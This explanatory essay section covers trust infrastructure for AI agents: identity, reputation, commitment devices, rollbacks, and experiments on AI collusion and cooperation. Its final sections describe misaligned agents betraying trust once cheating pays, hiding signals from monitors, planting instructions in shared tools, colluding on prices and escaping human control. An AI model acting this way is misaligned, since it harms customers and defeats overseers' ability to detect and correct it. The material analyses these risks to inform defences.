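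A cheat can also use many names at once, which is called a *Sybil attack*. For example, an agent could invent forty satisfied customers and have them all praise it. John Douceur's 2002 paper "The Sybil Attack" showed that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can always pose as several participants, except under unrealistic assumptions such as everyone having similar computing power. On Moltbook, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 human owners behind more than 1.5 million agents, or roughly 88 agents each. Running 88 agents isn't an attack in itself, but a rating system that counted agents would give such an owner 88 votes. Linking each agent to its principal would let the system count them as one.

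### Channels, commitments and reversals

Reputation works by excluding agents with a bad record from future business. Other mechanisms can limit the damage when nobody knows an agent's record or the record is wrong.

An *agent channel* separates agents' traffic from other traffic. The Lakeside could give agents their own software interface. If a planted instruction began to spread among agents, the hotel could close that channel while people kept booking through the website. A plain interface also has fewer places to hide an instruction than a web page, though ordinary text can still contain one. Chan and colleagues suggested attracting agents to such channels with simpler navigation and higher request limits. They warned in 2025 that the opportunity might not last, because agents could soon learn to use ordinary websites. Agents have since become much better at using websites, so these incentives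 are weaker, and attackers never had much reason to use the channel.

A marketplace operator can watch all the agents in its marketplace. It could look for sellers whose prices move together, and pause trading if something goes badly wrong, as stock exchanges do. Automated trading contributed to the "flash crash" of 2010, which temporarily wiped about $1 trillion off the value of US shares. A short compulsory delay before each transaction would slow such a crash and give people time to react. But if a failure spreads across several marketplaces and registries, all their operators need to act together. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* finds no body that has brought them together, and it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it stopped everyone's business.

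*Commitment devices* make promises binding. In escrow, a third party holds a hotel guest's money until the hotel has provided what it promised. In an assurance contract, such as a Kickstarter campaign, people pay only if enough others pledge too. A smart contract can release money automatically, but if payment depends on whether the room was clean, somebody must supply that information reliably.

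Software may also be able to make commitments that people can't. Hadfield and Koh discuss a 2004 result by Moshe Tennenholtz on programs that can read each other's source code. If both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and cheats otherwise, they cooperate even in a single round, because if either switched to a cheating program, the other's program would cheat too. Today's agents don't fit this scheme well. Their behaviour comes from billions of numbers inside a model, which nobody can read like ordinary code, and each agent would need proof that the other was running the program it had shown.

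Agents could also report one another's failures, including harm that the offending agent's deployer can't see. Such reports are one of the few ways to learn about agents that people run on their own computers. Chan and colleagues expect attackers to submit convincing false reports to distract investigators, so someone would have to filter the reports, perhaps by requiring proof that a real person is behind each one. Judging by the Hugging Face breach, agents would report little unless trained or instructed to.

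Rollbacks can repair some of the damage agents cause. An agent's software can save its state before each step and restore it later. A messaging service can withdraw an infected message before more agents read it. Two agents could agree in advance to cancel their deal if an independent monitor finds that one hijacked the other. But easy reversals may make users and developers careless, since somebody else bears part of the loss. Chan and colleagues suggest charging a premium or making the user pay part of each loss, as insurers do. Hotels would also struggle to plan if agents cancelled bookings at unpredictable rates. And a rollback can't make another company forget confidential data it has already read.

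### Do agents cooperate when cooperation pays?

Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, put six language models through four games in which everyone does better if all cooperate but each player can gain by cheating. The models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, and the instructions told each to maximise its own points. The researchers compared the plain games with several added mechanisms:

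- In *repetition*, a player kept meeting the same partner and could see the last three rounds.
- In *reputation*, it met a new partner each round and could see that partner's recent record.
- In *mediation*, players could hand over their move to a mediator with published rules, such as cooperating only if everyone else had handed over theirs.
- In *contracts*, players agreed on payments that depended on what each of them did.

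The players themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them. In the table, 0% means everyone cheats and 100% means everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most.

| Mechanism | Share of the gains from cooperation | After users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, with partners' earlier partners included | 23% | Not tested |
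| Reputation, with partners' own record only | 32% | Not tested |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

Without a mechanism, competition made things slightly worse. With repetition, mediation or contracts, it brought the simulated population close to full cooperation.

The results also show why one well-behaved model isn't enough. In the plain games, the newer models cheated almost every time, while the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in three of the four games. The others took advantage of it, so it earned less than it would have if everyone had cheated. In the simulation, users then abandoned the more cooperative models.

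Reputation worked surprisingly badly in this study. The prisoner's dilemma had the same threshold of 0.5 as the example above and a 0.8 chance of another round, so cooperation was a rational choice. But theory shows only that cooperation can last, and universal cheating is also stable. The models cooperated less often with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. Showing them more history didn't help, though the difference between 23% and 32% is well within the margin of error.

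Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) had more success with RepuNet, a reputation system for multi-agent systems (MASs), in *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*. Each agent keeps a written opinion of the agents it has met, with a score from −1 to 1, and updates it after each meeting. Agents also exchange gossip and choose whom to deal with in future. In a prisoner's dilemma, a resource-sharing task and an investment game, RepuNet prevented the collapse in cooperation that occurred without it. Cooperative agents formed tight clusters and cut off those that cheated. Removing any part of the system reduced cooperation.

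A likely reason for the difference is that RepuNet's agents could refuse to deal with a cheat. In the *CoopEval* experiments, players met at random, so they could punish a bad partner only by cheating in turn. But RepuNet's agents preferred to pass on praise rather than criticism, which would help a cheat with many false names. Neither experiment included cheats who return under new names, which is the problem that makes reputation hardest to use on the open internet.

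### Fines worked better than a written ban

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues tested outside punishment in a simulated market. Two AI-run firms repeatedly decided how much of several products to make, and prices fell as output rose. The firms could collude by specialising in different products so that they hardly competed. The researchers ran the market 90 times under each of three conditions. In the first, the firms simply pursued profit. In the second, their prompts included a ban on collusion. In the third, a program watched the firms' output and issued warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspensions.

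| | No rules | Written ban | Fines and suspensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average collusion, from 0 (none) to 4 (severe) | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The written ban made no reliable difference to collusion. When GPT-5 Mini ran both firms, average collusion rose from 2.93 to 3.60. Fines and suspensions reduced collusion in all six combinations of models, with a large overall reduction of 1.28 times the typical spread between runs. This gives some support to Arbel and colleagues' claim that legal penalties could steer AI agents directly. The agents responded to fines even though they had no use for money except to follow the researchers' instruction to make a profit.

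However, conditions were close to ideal for the enforcer. The firms couldn't change their names, hide their output or trade elsewhere. The program also punished concentration and specialisation, the same two signs used to measure collusion, so the firms may have learned to avoid those signs without competing much harder. Their profits fell by 16%, but part of that fall was the fines. Even with enforcement, 24% of runs ended in strong or severe collusion.

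Market rules can affect how much agents gain from trade even when no agent breaks them. In *Artificial Institutions*, Chupilkin (2026) had four AI buyers and four AI sellers trade under five sets of rules, keeping the goods, values and costs the same. The agents achieved 88.6% of the possible gains from trade when a central system collected and matched sealed bids, but 56.4% when random pairs bargained. Averaged across the five sets of rules, each model's results ranged from 57% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 81% for GPT-5. Changing the rules therefore moved the average by 32 percentage points, compared with 24 for changing the model.

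The best rules also depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Flash achieved 100% efficiency with sealed bids but 35% in a continuous auction, where Claude reached 81%. A marketplace that chose its rules by testing one model could get poor results if its customers used others. The study measured efficiency rather than safety, and used one small market.

None of these experiments compared infrastructure with training. The written ban was an instruction in a prompt, which is much weaker than training a model not to collude. All four experiments used models that are now at least a generation old. The experiments show that outside rules can change how a group of agents behaves, but not how much those rules would add if the models had already been trained to compete fairly.

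### Lasting names can help a cartel

The mathematics of punishment also applies to price-fixing. If two hotels both charge high prices, they are cooperating at their guests' expense. Either could gain for a while by undercutting the other, but a lasting name lets the other hotel recognise the undercutter and punish it. The identity system that protects the engineer from a dishonest hotel may therefore also help hotels maintain an agreement to overcharge her.

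In the market with no rules, each firm knew its only rival and could see the last 30 rounds, and half the runs reached severe collusion. The researchers didn't test firms that were unable to recognise each other, so it isn't clear how much identity contributed. The Hugging Face breach is a more direct example of identity tools aiding harmful coordination, because the agents used digital signatures to authenticate messages while coordinating their attack. Chan and colleagues similarly worry that commitment devices may help agents cooperate against outsiders, including people less able to use such tools.

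A marketplace could reduce collusion by hiding sellers' names from one another while letting a regulator see them. This would do little on a street with two hotels, where each can guess who the other is. Removing names altogether would let one seller pose as five competitors and make a market look competitive when it isn't.

### What training and infrastructure can each supply

| Property | Training | Infrastructure |
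|---|---|---|
| Good intent | The main source, but nobody can yet verify it reliably | Can make harm less profitable, but leaves the agent's goals as they were |
| Competence | The main source | Can check work and provide rules that agents handle well |
| Traceability | An agent may report its actions honestly but can't prove that it has | IDs, signatures and records kept by others |
| Limits on authority | An agent may respect them until somebody tricks it | A bank or website refuses the action |
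| Revocation | An agent may stop when told to | Services stop accepting its credentials, though the software may keep running |
| Compensation | None | Bonds, insurance and some reversals |

The case for relying on infrastructure is strongest for limits on an agent's authority. A bank that refuses payments above $400 doesn't need to know whether the agent is honest, confused or hostile. The limit has to work only at the bank, while training would have to work in every model anyone might use, including downloaded models whose users have removed the safeguards. In Nguyen and Husain's tests, ordinary code stopped every request with an expired certificate, whichever model the agent used.

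Compensation is a simpler case, because a victim needs somebody who can pay, and training an agent doesn't provide that. Traceability and revocation also have to come from outside the agent, although they work only where other parties keep records and check credentials. Infrastructure can be enough to provide these properties in ordinary commerce. A hotel can accept an agent's booking without solving the problem of AI motives, just as it can accept a guest without knowing whether they are a good person.

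### Fast, capable and misaligned agents

That argument weakens if an agent is trying to defeat the system. Speed is one reason. Suppose a hostile agent makes ten payments of $20 a second, and the bank takes five minutes to notice and revoke its access. By then it has spent

10 × $20 × 300 = $60,000

A spending cap of $1,000 would have stopped the agent after five seconds, without anyone having to notice a problem. Limits set in advance are therefore much more useful against fast agents than alarms and investigations. But if the agent can recruit 99 others, each with its own $1,000 cap, the possible loss rises to $100,000.

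A capable agent can also behave well until cheating is worth more than its reputation. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls this "last-mile betrayal". In the repeated game, an agent that loses its good name loses

δ(R − P) ÷ (1 − δ)

With δ = 0.9, this comes to 18 points. Such an agent will keep its word over small sums, but its record gives no protection if cheating on a single deal would earn it an extra 20 points. A marketplace could demand a deposit that covers the difference. No deposit would deter an agent that expected to escape human control altogether, because it would have no use for its account, name or customers afterward.

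Because the infrastructure is software, an agent can attack it. The agent might steal a trusted agent's key, fill a registry with false identities, or plant instructions in a tool that thousands of agents use. Agents can also hide signals in ordinary messages, or in the timing and size of their bids, so a monitor may detect nothing unusual. If developers train their agents to avoid setting off the monitor, the agents may learn to hide their behaviour better. For this reason, *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends keeping the monitor's scores out of training.

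Tight limits on an agent's authority are the most dependable defence, but they suit only jobs that need little authority. Restricting a booking agent to spending $400 at one hotel sacrifices little. But an agent that maintains a hospital's computers must be able to change them, and one that does AI research may need large amounts of computing power and access to the models. A single permitted action could do enormous damage in either job. As an agent's authority grows, its safety depends more on its good intent, which infrastructure can't provide.
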